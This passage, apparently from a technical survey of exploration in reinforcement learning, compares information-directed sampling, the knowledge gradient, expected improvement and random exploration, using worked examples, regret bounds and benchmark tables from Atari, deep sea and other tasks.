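Russo and Van Roy obtained these limits by bounding the ratio for Thompson sampling, and the ratio for IDS is never higher. The same guarantees therefore hold for Thompson sampling, so they don't show that IDS is better. A similar limit applies when only the final choice matters. If an agent always takes the action that gives the most information about which action is best, the expected regret of its final choice is at most √(λH/T), where λ is the limit on the lowest ratio.

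### A case where the knowledge gradient is zero

In the example with two actions, one success raises the estimated reward of action 2 from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. No single result can change which action looks best, so the KG of action 2 is zero. An agent that follows the online KG rule always takes action 1, however many steps remain, and its expected regret over 1,000 steps is 50.

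Two successes in a row, which happen 16% of the time, would raise the estimate to 0.60. An agent that tries action 2 twice before deciding gives up 0.30 in expected reward, then gains an average of 0.0156 per later step, or about 15.6 over the remaining steps. Under IDS the agent does try action 2, because even one result changes the probability that action 2 is best. KG is zero for action 2 whenever the better case has a probability of 25% or less. Russo and Van Roy's printed formula for this step gives the probability of the better case instead of the expected reward, but the 25% threshold is correct.

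KG(*), which averages the value over many repeated measurements, would solve this problem. It fails on another example, in which one of d components is valuable and the agent doesn't know which. The agent can test any group of components at once, and a group of m gives a reward of 1/m if it contains the valuable one and nothing otherwise. A safe action always gives 1/2. Only a test of a single component can immediately lead to something better than the safe action, so testing half of the remaining components has a KG of zero, even though it rules out half of the possibilities. With a long horizon, the KG agent therefore tests components one by one, about 512 on average if d is 1,024. The results contain no noise, so repeating a test adds nothing and KG(*) behaves the same way. An agent that follows IDS rules out half of the remaining components with each test and finds the valuable one in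 ten tests.

Russo and Van Roy also compared the methods on ordinary bandit problems, where the older methods work well. The first two columns of the table give average regret over 1,000 steps with ten unrelated actions. In the third column, the agent has 30 actions whose rewards depend on five parameters. For the last two columns, they used a faster version of IDS that replaces information gain with a variance.

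| Method | Success or failure | Gaussian rewards | Linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| KG(*) | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |
| Bayes UCB (upper confidence bounds from the belief) | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| KG | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |

With Gaussian rewards, IDS did worse than both KG(*) and a confidence-bound method whose bonus Russo and Van Roy had tuned for the problem. KG's results varied widely between runs. With success-or-failure rewards, its regret was below 0.7 in the best tenth of runs and above 159 in the worst tenth, where the agent had probably settled on a poor option. With Gaussian rewards, KG had the lowest median regret of any method, at 25.9.

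The length of the task also matters. Unlike KG, IDS doesn't account for how many steps remain. With Gaussian rewards, KG had slightly lower regret than IDS over 100 steps (25.4 against 27.3) and higher regret over 2,000 (80.0 against 68.4).

### A connection with Fisher information

An agent can also use IDS without a prior belief. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) develops such a version for bandits with linear rewards and connects IDS to Fisher information.

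Suppose action x has an expected reward of x·θ, with noise of variance 1. The Fisher information about θ is V = Σxxᵀ over the actions taken. To be confident of its choice after n steps, the agent needs enough information to rule out every parameter value ν under which a different action would be best. The condition is

½ (ν − θ)ᵀ V (ν − θ) ≥ ln n.

The least regret possible while meeting this condition sets a long-run lower limit on the regret of any algorithm that works on all such problems.

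For example, let θ = (1, 0), and let the agent choose between the actions (1, 0), (0.9, 0.2) and (0, 1), with expected rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. If the second parameter were 0.5 or more, the second action would be at least as good as the first. Ruling this out takes 8 ln n units of information about the second parameter. Each trial of the second action provides 0.04 units and loses 0.1 in reward relative to the first action, for a total loss of 20 ln n. Each trial of the third action provides one unit and loses 1, for a total of 8 ln n, so the agent loses less reward by learning from the worst action.

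Thompson sampling and confidence-bound methods take only actions that might still be the best, so they tend to miss such opportunities. In Kirschner and colleagues' version of IDS, the agent estimates regret from confidence bounds and measures information by how well an action distinguishes its current estimate from the nearest alternatives. They proved that the regret approaches the lower limit in the long run and never exceeds the order of d√n log n. The long-run guarantee is not very informative for short tasks, because the remaining terms can grow exponentially as the gaps between actions shrink.

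The analysis also reduces the computation IDS needs. The agent can always mix the action that currently looks best with a single, more informative action, so it has to check only k combinations instead of every pair of the k actions.

### Expected improvement as a ceiling on the knowledge gradient

Expected improvement (EI) is a common criterion in optimisation. If f(a) is the unknown true reward of action a and V is the best current estimate, then

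EI(a) = E[ max(f(a) − V, 0) ].

For every action except the current leader, EI equals the value of perfect information that Dearden and colleagues used. Osband (2026) proved in *Delightful Exploration* that KG is never larger than EI when the agent's beliefs about the actions are independent.

Under independent beliefs, a trial of action a changes only the estimate of a. The agent gains only if the new estimate exceeds V, and the gain is the difference. The new estimate is an average over the true values that are still possible, and any values below V lower it. The EI formula instead counts each value below V as zero gain, so the average gain under EI is at least as large.

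If beliefs are correlated, a trial of one action may improve the estimates of others, and EI does not count this benefit. Russo and Van Roy give an example in which one of K ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. Another action, the revealing action, gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action, so one trial identifies the winner. With K = 10, the revealing action has the highest estimate, 0.146. Its KG is 1 − 0.146 = 0.854, because the agent can get a reward of 1 from then on. Its EI is only 0.048, because its own reward is never more than 0.5. Each ordinary action has an EI of 0.085, so an agent following EI tries one of those and may need several attempts to find the winner.

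Osband uses EI to test, with little computation, whether an action is worth trying. The agent normally takes the action that looks best. On a shrinking share of steps it considers another action, but only if that action's EI multiplied by its surprisal reaches a fixed threshold. Surprisal measures how unlikely the agent would otherwise be to take the action. With Osband's settings and an agent that is otherwise greedy, the EI must be at least 0.01.

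In the two-action example, the EI of action 2 is a quarter of the probability of the better case, so it starts at 0.05 and passes the test, although KG is zero. After two failures, that probability falls to 2.7%, the EI drops below 0.01, and the agent stops trying action 2. If action 2 is the better one, its first two trials both fail with probability 1/16. Under IDS, the agent would still try it about 3% of the time after those failures.

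Stopping exploration early makes sense when there are too many actions to learn about. In Osband's 1,000-step simulations, the method's regret stayed almost constant as the number of actions grew, while the regret of Thompson sampling and ε-greedy rose. With uniform priors, the agent tries no new action while its best estimate is above 0.86. The method has no general regret bound, and Osband warns that it may stop exploring too soon under less favourable priors.

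### Many steps and learning targets

When actions change the state, an agent may have to take several steps before it learns anything. Those steps incur regret but yield no information, so their one-step information ratio is infinite. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) replaces the information gained in one step with the average gain per step over the next τ steps. The regret bound and its proof keep the same form as before.

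They also let the designer decide what the agent should learn, which they call the learning target. A full description of a realistic environment may need a practically unlimited number of bits, and an agent that pursued them all could spend its whole life on irrelevant details. A good target needs few bits, but is enough for a good policy. The expected regret is then at most

√(information in the target × sum of the information ratios) + regret of the policy based on the target.

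Suppose there are 1,000 options, each with an average reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent needs 10 bits of information to identify the best one, but only about 4.7 bits to identify the first option on the list with an average above 0.9. That option is on average about 0.05 worse than the best, so a lower target suits short tasks better than long ones.

Lu and colleagues' version of IDS for such problems, value-IDS, still evaluates one action at a time. It measures how much the agent would learn about the target if it could immediately observe the action's long-run value Q. An action that starts a long route to an uncertain reward therefore counts as informative from the first step.

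Lu and colleagues analyzed value-IDS on a chain of τ states. In each state the agent can stop and collect a known reward or move on. The end of the chain has an unknown reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent that chooses randomly in every state of a 20-state chain reaches the end about once in 524,000 attempts, and the regret of ε-greedy grows exponentially with τ. They proved that the regret of value-IDS over T steps is at most ½√(τT/2). For 5,000 attempts at the 20-state chain, or 100,000 steps, this bound is 500, or 0.1 per attempt.

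Suppose stopping in the first state gives a reward of 0.8 and stopping later gives none. Stopping at once has an expected regret of 0.1. Moving on has an expected regret of 0.4 but would reveal the one missing bit. The ratio is lowest when the agent moves on a third of the time. After moving on, it always continues, because it has no reward to lose by doing so. On average, the agent stops at once on two attempts before it first moves on, so its total expected regret is 0.6. Moving on at the first attempt would give an expected regret of only 0.4, so the rule delays exploration too much when the task is long.

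### Deep networks and whole trajectories

Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2019) applied IDS to deep reinforcement learning in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained several value estimates on different samples of the data and used the disagreement between them as the uncertainty σ about each Q value. Another network estimated the random variation ρ of the returns. The agent then took the action with the lowest ratio of squared estimated regret to log(1 + σ²/ρ²).

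Dividing by ρ² lowers the information score of actions whose results are merely random. If σ is 1, the score is 0.69 for an action with ρ = 1 and 0.01 for one with ρ = 10. On Atari video games, then the standard test, the method scored higher than the deep-learning exploration methods that Nikolov and colleagues compared it with. Those results are now of historical interest, and the theory for bandits does not cover the approximations the method uses.

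Mehta and colleagues (2022) used a different target in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*. The agent samples several environments from its belief about how its actions change the state, and plans the best trajectory in each. It then looks for a sequence of actions from whose observations it expects to learn most about which trajectory is best in the real environment. Unlike IDS, the method ignores the reward lost along the way, so it suits practice before a final attempt.

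In the earlier ten-bump problem, such an agent would study the bump at its goal, just as if it minimised the task-weighted trace, but without needing a Hessian. Across control tasks with few or moderately many variables, Mehta and colleagues' method needed about half as many samples as strong exploration baselines and about 1/200 as many as methods that learn without a model of the environment. The planning takes a lot of computation because the agent must solve the task in many sampled environments.

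### Adding information to the reward

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the agent maximises its expected information gain plus its expected reward multiplied by a fixed weight β. Researchers have often proposed this as a model of how animals explore. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies how this objective affects regret in problems with finitely many states and actions.

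Information gain shrinks too fast to be a reliable exploration bonus. After N visits to a state and action, the error in the estimated value of the next state is typically of order 1/√N, but the information gained from one more visit is of order 1/N. After 10,000 visits these are 0.01 and 0.0001, apart from constants. An agent that uses information gain as its bonus soon has almost no reason to correct an estimate that may still be wrong. Kandemir and Çelikok constructed a problem with four states and two actions in which an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action permanently abandons the best action with probability at least 1/24. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever fixed weight the designer gives the bonus.

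The usual form of active inference chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. It avoids this trap, but the agent never stops taking bad actions. With β = 1, two actions and episodes of two steps, the agent takes each action at least 6.8% of the time under the mildest allowed prior. A separate term in the theory rewards the agent for visiting states it cannot predict. As with the noisy television, these states keep attracting the agent, and regret keeps growing steadily even if the agent knows the environment perfectly.

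Kandemir and Çelikok corrected the bonus by taking the square root of the information gain and multiplying it by the range of the values. With this bonus, regret grows as the square root of the number of steps. IDS already includes this square root. If the information ratio is at most λ and a step's information gain is g, the step's expected regret is at most √(λg), so a gain of 1/N allows a regret of order 1/√N.

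With a fixed reward, the corrected version is still no better than existing methods. Bayes-UCBVI, which derives its bonus from the uncertainty about the value itself, has a guarantee that is better by a factor of the square root of the number of states an action can lead to. Information gain is more useful when an opponent picks a new reward each episode after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI can then permanently abandon the best action, because its bonus is reliable for rewards fixed in advance but not for ones chosen to exploit its errors. This problem doesn't arise when rewards change on a schedule fixed beforehand. The corrected bonus avoids it by covering all possible rewards at once.

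### What each criterion requires

The table compares IDS with KG and the task-weighted form of Fisher information, where k is the number of actions.

| | KG | IDS | Task-weighted Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A belief about the value of each action, and the size of the noise | A belief that gives the chance that each action is best | A model with unknown parameters, an estimate of them, and the cost function of the final task |
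| What the agent optimises | The expected rise in the best estimate after one observation, plus current reward if it counts | Squared expected regret per unit of information about the best action | tr(H F⁻¹), which approximates the excess cost of the final controller |
| Computation | Grows as k for independent Gaussian beliefs and k² log k for correlated ones | Integration or sampling to find each action's regret and information, then a check of up to k² pairs | Second derivatives of the cost, and a search over exploration policies, once per stage |

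Russo and Van Roy timed IDS and KG on bandit problems. With ten options and success-or-failure rewards, an IDS decision took 11 milliseconds and a KG decision took 0.04. With 70 options, IDS took 186 milliseconds and KG took about 0.02. The gap was much smaller with 30 actions and linear rewards, where KG has to account for correlations. IDS then took 8.6 milliseconds, KG took 4.8, and KG(*) took 590. None of these times matters for a robot that needs a minute for each trial, but 186 milliseconds may be too slow for a web service that must answer thousands of requests a second.

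## When is uniform random exploration enough?

Uniform random exploration needs no beliefs, no model and almost no computation, so a directed method has to save enough interactions to justify the extra modeling and computation. Random exploration needs only a few times as much data as a directed method in some problems, but would practically never reach the reward in others.

### The arithmetic of coverage

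Coverage efficiency is the number of interactions an agent needs to reach a given coverage. Suppose 100 states lie in a line, and the agent starts at the left end and moves one state left or right at each step. At the left end it can only move right. An agent that always moves right reaches the other end in 99 steps. An agent that moves at random needs 99² = 9,801 steps on average.

To see why, number the states from 0 and let hᵢ be the average number of steps from the agent's first arrival in state i to its first arrival in state i + 1. At the end, h₀ = 1. From any later state, the agent moves right half the time and is done in one step. Otherwise it falls back to state i − 1, has to return to i, and then tries again:

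hᵢ = 1 + ½(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ), so hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + 2.

The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first 99 odd numbers add up to 99², or 9,801 steps. The random agent takes 99 times as long on average as the directed one, and this ratio grows in proportion to the line's length. A fast simulator can run 9,801 steps in negligible time. On a robot that needs a minute per step, they take almost a week, compared with under two hours for the directed sweep.

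This quadratic growth depends on left and right being equally likely. If a current carries the agent left on 60% of its steps, the recurrence becomes hᵢ = 2.5 + 1.5hᵢ₋₁, and crossing the line takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. An ε-greedy agent's own choices cause a similar drift whenever its estimates are wrong. With ε = 0.1 and estimates that favour going left, it moves right only 5% of the time. It needs about 290,000 steps to get five states away from the left end, compared with 25 for a purely random agent.

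Theorists measure coverage by the cover time, which *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) defines as the number of steps an agent needs to have a one-half probability of trying every action in every state. The paper cites Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), who use the exploring policy's cover time to put an upper bound on the data needed by Q-learning, a standard way of learning values.

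### Rewards that need a long run of correct choices

If a reward requires 20 particular binary choices in a row, a uniformly random policy succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduces a test problem based on this, called "deep sea". The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either a treasure with reward 1 or a bomb with reward −1, and the agent can open it only by going right at all N steps. Each step to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N. The agent doesn't know at first which of its two actions moves it right, and this can differ from state to state.

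The table applies Osband and colleagues' learning times to three grid sizes. The figures are numbers of episodes.

| Method | Growth | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | In proportion to N | About 5 | About 10 | About 25 |
| Optimistic | In proportion to N | About 10 at most | About 20 at most | About 50 at most |
| Randomised value functions | In proportion to N | About 20 | About 40 | About 100 |
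| Random noise added to the best-looking action | 2ᴺ | 1,024 | 1 million | 10¹⁵ |
| One-step value of information | Unlimited | – | – | – |
| Always the best-looking action | Unlimited | – | – | – |

The optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it sees otherwise. In each episode it learns the correct action in at least one more state along the route, so it reaches the chest within about N episodes. The randomised agent draws a plausible value function from its beliefs before each episode and follows it throughout. The draw is optimistic about half the time, so this agent needs roughly twice as many episodes.

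An agent that looks one step ahead does worse than random noise. Once it knows which action means "left" in the first state, going right costs a little and teaches it nothing immediately, so it never goes right again. The one-step knowledge gradient has this flaw. (Osband and colleagues' discussion gives 2ᴺ episodes for the last two rows, but their own table has the correct value, infinity.)

The figure of 2ᴺ can also understate how many episodes exploration by random noise needs, because it assumes equal odds at every step. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has come to prefer "left" goes right with probability 1/20 at each step, so it would need about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, episodes for N = 20.

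Neural networks keep most of the advantage of deep exploration. In tests with N = 20, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that an ensemble of networks that randomises its value estimates needed 5,210 episodes. That is about 1/200 of the number random noise needs, but 130 times the 40 or so in the table. The paper also found that an agent needs a prior to explore here, because early episodes contain no reward and an agent whose uncertainty comes only from resampling its data has no basis for predicting any.

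A directed method can also fail on such problems. Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a bonus in states where one network cannot yet predict the output of another, fixed network, which usually means the states are new. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RND missed the best policy in most deep-sea runs and learned nothing on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A method that applied its bonus to the value estimates learned fastest on both.

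The number of episodes that random actions need grows exponentially with the number of correct choices required, but this is not a problem when few choices are required. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) compared uniform random actions with a trained exploration policy on a grid with short episodes and on a chain. On the grid, random actions were slightly better. On the chain, the agent needed seven correct binary choices, which takes 128 episodes on average with random actions.

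### Noise that persists

Dabney and colleagues attribute much of ε-greedy's weakness to its lack of persistence. Each random action is independent of the last, so the agent keeps undoing its own moves. Their alternative, εz-greedy, picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where n is chosen with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of these runs last a single step, but 3% last 20 steps or more. In a version of the deep sea where the same action always moves the agent right, an agent that always explored this way would reach a chest at depth 20 at least once every 64 episodes on average, compared with about once every million episodes if it chose each action independently at random.

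The method is still undirected, since it ignores what the agent has learned. It relies on each action having much the same effect everywhere. Dabney and colleagues point out that it should do worse than ordinary ε-greedy on a grid full of mines, or in the original deep sea environment, where the effects of the actions change from state to state. It can also waste thousands of steps running into a wall.

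Random goals are another way to make noise persist. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) give the agent a new random reward function in each episode and train it to pursue that reward alongside the real one. They tested this in a four-room grid of 50 × 50 states with no real reward. After 2.5 million steps, an agent with ordinary action noise had stayed mostly in its starting room, while the agent with random goals had spread over all four.

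For continuous actions such as motor commands, exploration usually uses either Gaussian noise, which is independent at each step, or Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts slowly. If each push has size 0.1, 100 pushes typically move an object a distance of 1 when their signs are random, but 10 when the sign stays the same. With common default settings, the direction of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise stays correlated for several hundred steps.

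*How does the type of exploration-noise affect returns and exploration* (Hollenstein, Saveriano and colleagues) compares two types of exploration noise in four simulated environments. Purely random policies ran for 100,000 steps without learning, 50 times for each setting.

- On a pendulum that the agent must swing upright, drifting noise covered more states and earned more reward, because independent pushes tend to cancel the energy that earlier ones built up.
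- On Mountain Car, the two kinds of noise covered similar ground, but Gaussian noise spent much more energy on it.
- In a small two-dimensional arena, Gaussian noise covered the space more evenly, because drifting noise got stuck at the edges.
- On a one-legged hopping robot, more coverage went with less reward.

Hollenstein and colleagues found that the size of the noise sometimes mattered more than its type. No single setting was best everywhere, so "random exploration" in a benchmark can mean baselines of very different strength. They left open whether these differences carry over to learning.

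### Why noise is enough in linear systems

Suppose an agent controls a linear system, whose next state is Ax + Bu plus noise. It starts at rest and applies independent random inputs u with variance σ². If the state has d variables, then after d steps the inputs have given it a covariance of

σ² (BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᵈ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵈ⁻¹)ᵀ).

This matrix is invertible exactly when the system is controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can move the state from any point to any other. Random inputs to a controllable system therefore spread the state in every direction. The inputs are also independent of the state, so the agent can separate the effect of A from that of B.

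For example, suppose a cart starts at rest at position 0. At each step, its position increases by its velocity, and its velocity increases by an independent random push of variance 1. After pushes u₁ and u₂, the velocity is u₁ + u₂ and the position is u₁. Their covariance matrix has variances of 2 and 1, a covariance of 1 and a determinant of 1. Because the determinant is not zero, position and velocity are not perfectly correlated, even though the pushes act only on the velocity. If a second cart had no motor and no link to the first, pushing the first would reveal nothing about how the second moves.

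The Fisher information about every entry of A and B thus grows in proportion to the number of episodes N, and the errors shrink as 1/√N. Directed exploration can improve the constant factor but not this rate. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' drone simulation, the gain was about a factor of two, although they also constructed linear systems where it was far larger.

The argument fails for nonlinear systems because the agent may have to visit a particular state to learn a particular parameter. Let x′ = 0.8x + u, with random inputs of variance 1. In the long run x has a standard deviation of 1.67, so it is above 5 at about one step in 740 and above 10 at about one step in a billion. This doesn't matter in the linear system, because the coefficient 0.8 is the same everywhere and the agent can estimate it from data near zero. But if another force acts only near 10, like the bump at the goal in the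 ten-bump example, the agent will almost never observe it.

Adding noise to the controls is still common in robotics and control. According to the survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), no one yet knows how to design exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together.

### The effective horizon

The deep sea shows how badly random exploration can fail, but deep reinforcement learning has succeeded on many tasks with little else. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, set out to explain why. They analysed a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which settles the agent's actions one time step at a time:

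1. From the current step, the agent tries every possible sequence of its next k actions.
2. After each sequence it acts uniformly at random until the episode ends. It repeats this m times and averages the returns.
3. It fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience, or T²Aᴴ where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It is roughly how far ahead the agent must search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide to the rest.

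Uniform random exploration is enough when partial success increases the return. Suppose an episode has 20 binary choices and each correct choice gives a reward of 1. Under random play, a correct first choice raises the average return from 9.5 to 10.5, and the later choices add a standard deviation of 2.2. With 40 episodes for each action, the agent picks the correct one about 98% of the time. The whole task takes 2 × 40 × 20 = 1,600 episodes, and the effective horizon is at most 6.3. These figures stay the same if the entire reward comes at the end of the episode, because GORP uses only the total. If the reward comes only when all 20 choices are correct, the effective horizon is about 20, and the agent again needs about a million episodes.

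To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues used 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. They computed every state and transition in each environment, and some had tens of millions of states. They then trained PPO and DQN, two standard deep-learning algorithms that explore with random actions, for five million steps in each environment.

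In 104 of the 155 environments, the agent could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under the uniformly random policy. PPO found an optimal policy in 77% of these and in 29% of the others. The table shows how well several theoretical bounds ranked the environments by the amount of data the algorithms needed, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN |
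|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about T × Aᵀ | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Episodes a random agent needs to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Bound for directed exploration with confidence bonuses | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Data the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon ranked the environments for PPO and DQN about as well as either algorithm's results ranked them for the other. It also separated the environments an algorithm would solve from those it would not, with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its predictions of the number of training steps needed are less accurate. For the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, an effective horizon of 10.2 gives about 180 million training steps, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million. The worst-case bound is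 10²⁵.

It was less accurate at predicting the effect of reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier. Across 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the data needed was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound had a higher correlation for DQN, at 0.70.

The theory covers only deterministic problems with a small set of actions. Computing the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment, so a designer can't know it in advance for a new task. Running GORP for a while is a practical substitute, since it found an optimal policy with less data than DQN in more than half of the environments.

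### Exploration bonuses on Atari games

For years, Atari games were the main test of exploration with neural networks. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gave agents a bonus for states that a statistical model estimated to be rare, and reported rapid progress on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very few rewards. Researchers then competed for high scores on that game.

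Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether the progress was real. They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, with its settings fixed, and trained it five times per game for 200 million frames each time. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran them on 60 games. The table gives scores after 50 million frames on the seven games classed as hard to explore. CTS and PixelCNN estimate how often the agent has seen similar states, while RND and ICM reward it for what it cannot predict.

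| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 1,161 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 954 | 951 |
| Pitfall! | −4 | −4 | −14 | −10 | −13 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 680 | 12,156 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,347 | 1,921 | 1,444 | 2,076 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,426 | 1,443 |

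Every bonus beat ε-greedy on the game used for tuning. On the other games, the bonuses and ε-greedy performed similarly, apart from ICM's high score on Private Eye. Across all 60 games at this stage, RND scored higher than ε-greedy on 33 and lower on 26, about the split we would expect if RND made no difference. CTS scored higher on only 19. It almost quadrupled the ε-greedy score on Seaquest, but on Robotank it scored 5 to ε-greedy's 62.

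Neither tuning on five easier games nor training for a billion frames changed the conclusion. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of bonuses because it replays rare but important experiences more often. Games that were once hard for ε-greedy had become manageable with a better learning algorithm.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) note in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the study, that they used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that its inventors had found critical. Second, all four bonuses reward novelty whether or not it matters for the score. The knowledge gradient and task-weighted Fisher information try to correct this weakness, but the study did not test them.

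Dabney and colleagues found a similar pattern on 57 games with R2D2, a stronger agent trained on 30 billion frames. Scores are multiples of human performance, and the shortfall is how far the agent falls below humans on average.

| Exploration | Median score | Mean score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2's own ε-greedy | 16.44 | 39.55 | 0.102 |
| εz-greedy | 17.77 | 40.16 | 0.077 |
| Randomised value estimates | 16.62 | 37.69 | 0.096 |
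| RND | 11.14 | 42.17 | 0.151 |

RND often did best on the hard games but lost a good deal on the other games. Persistent noise gained less on the hard games but lost almost nothing on the others.

### Random search over policies

An agent can also randomise its policy instead of its actions. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) applies this to simulated walking robots with linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The method adds a random change to all the weights, runs one episode with the change and one with its opposite, and moves the weights towards whichever earned more reward. Each round averages these updates over many random changes.

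Random search over policies matched or exceeded the data efficiency of the best published methods on the standard walking tasks. On the hardest task, a humanoid, half of 100 runs reached the target reward within 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 1,000 processor-minutes. Another policy-search method needed about 14,400. Results varied greatly from run to run, and some high-scoring policies did not score well consistently. On a linear control problem with unknown dynamics, random search came close to the best controller but needed more data than methods that learned a model.

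Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2020) explained in *Exploration in Action Space* that searching over a policy's weights should work better than adding noise to its actions when there are fewer weights than the number of motors times the number of steps. Adding noise to the actions means a separate random choice for every motor at every step, while adding it to the policy means one for every weight. For a simulated two-legged walker with 6 motors and episodes of about 1,000 steps, action noise takes about 6,000 random choices, while a linear policy with 17 sensor readings has only 102 weights.

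Experiments on three problems compared exploring over actions with exploring over policy weights. Exploring over actions was clearly better in two one-step tasks, recognising handwritten digits with a network of 21,840 weights and linear regression with many inputs. In a control problem with 100 state variables and one input, it was better for episodes of up to 40 steps. The predicted crossover was at 100 steps, but exploring over weights did not pull ahead until 160. Random search over policy weights did well on the walking robots because a few weights were enough to make them walk, an advantage it doesn't have on tasks that need a large network.

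### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In some recent experiments, agents learned well without added exploration. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart with ε = 0.1 and with ε = 0. Both settings worked, but training without random actions produced the most stable controllers, the best of which kept its error under 0.8 degrees. These runs used a shaped reward that guided the agent from the start. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained agents only to maximise reward, with no exploration mechanism, and still got competitive results on bandits and grid worlds. Those agents could remember earlier attempts, and their situations recurred, so what they learned from an early mistake helped them later.

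*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained an agent to adjust a setting of an optimisation algorithm while the algorithm ran. The agent explored too little, but raising ε, the probability of taking a random action, from 0.2 to as much as 0.5 barely changed its learning curves.

The clearest recent case for directed exploration comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 interactive puzzle games. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents an agent that writes a program to model each game and explores where the model is most likely to be wrong. The evaluation allowed 400 actions per game.

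| Exploration | Score | Levels cleared, of 183 | Games solved, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed by model errors | 65.97 | 141 | 13 |
| Directed part removed | 52.96 | 115 | 8 |
| Directed part replaced by 10% random moves towards objects | 39.49 | 106 | 7 |

The random moves did worse than no replacement, which makes sense when every action counts against a tight limit. In a separate game-by-game comparison, the directed agent scored 78.40 and the stripped-down agent scored 58.16. The average gain of 20 points has a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be luck.

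### What makes a comparison fair

Each method should get the same number of interactions, including those spent on tuning and pre-training. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known results for RND used 1.97 billion frames, while those for the older count-based bonus used 100 million, so much of the apparent progress could have come from the extra data.

The learning algorithm should also be the same, so that only the exploration differs. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) builds every exploration method on one standard agent with shared settings, and reports means and standard errors over five runs. Using the same agent can put a method at a disadvantage, though. One competing method originally trained its policy inside a learned model of the world, and the comparison removed that part.

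A fair comparison requires tuning the random baseline as much as the new method. In the energy-storage experiment, the knowledge gradient had a tuned prior and beat ε-greedy by a wide margin. In the pole-balancing task, where van den Berg tuned the random baselines, the knowledge gradient's lead was much smaller. The tasks differ, so tuning explains only part of this difference, but a very weak baseline is still a reason to doubt the comparison.

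Five runs are often too few to compare two methods. Suppose two equally good methods each solve a task in half of their runs. With five runs each, one will beat the other by three or more successes about 11% of the time. With 50 runs each, a gap of 30 or more would almost never appear by chance. The comparison should also cover several tasks, since a method tuned and tested on one game may work only on that game.

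Finally, the importance of computing time depends on how long each interaction takes. Suppose a directed method needs 100 trials where random exploration needs 200, but computes for ten seconds before each trial. On a robot with one-minute trials, the directed method finishes in 117 minutes and random exploration in 200. In a simulator that completes a trial in a tenth of a second, the directed method takes 17 minutes and random exploration takes 20 seconds.

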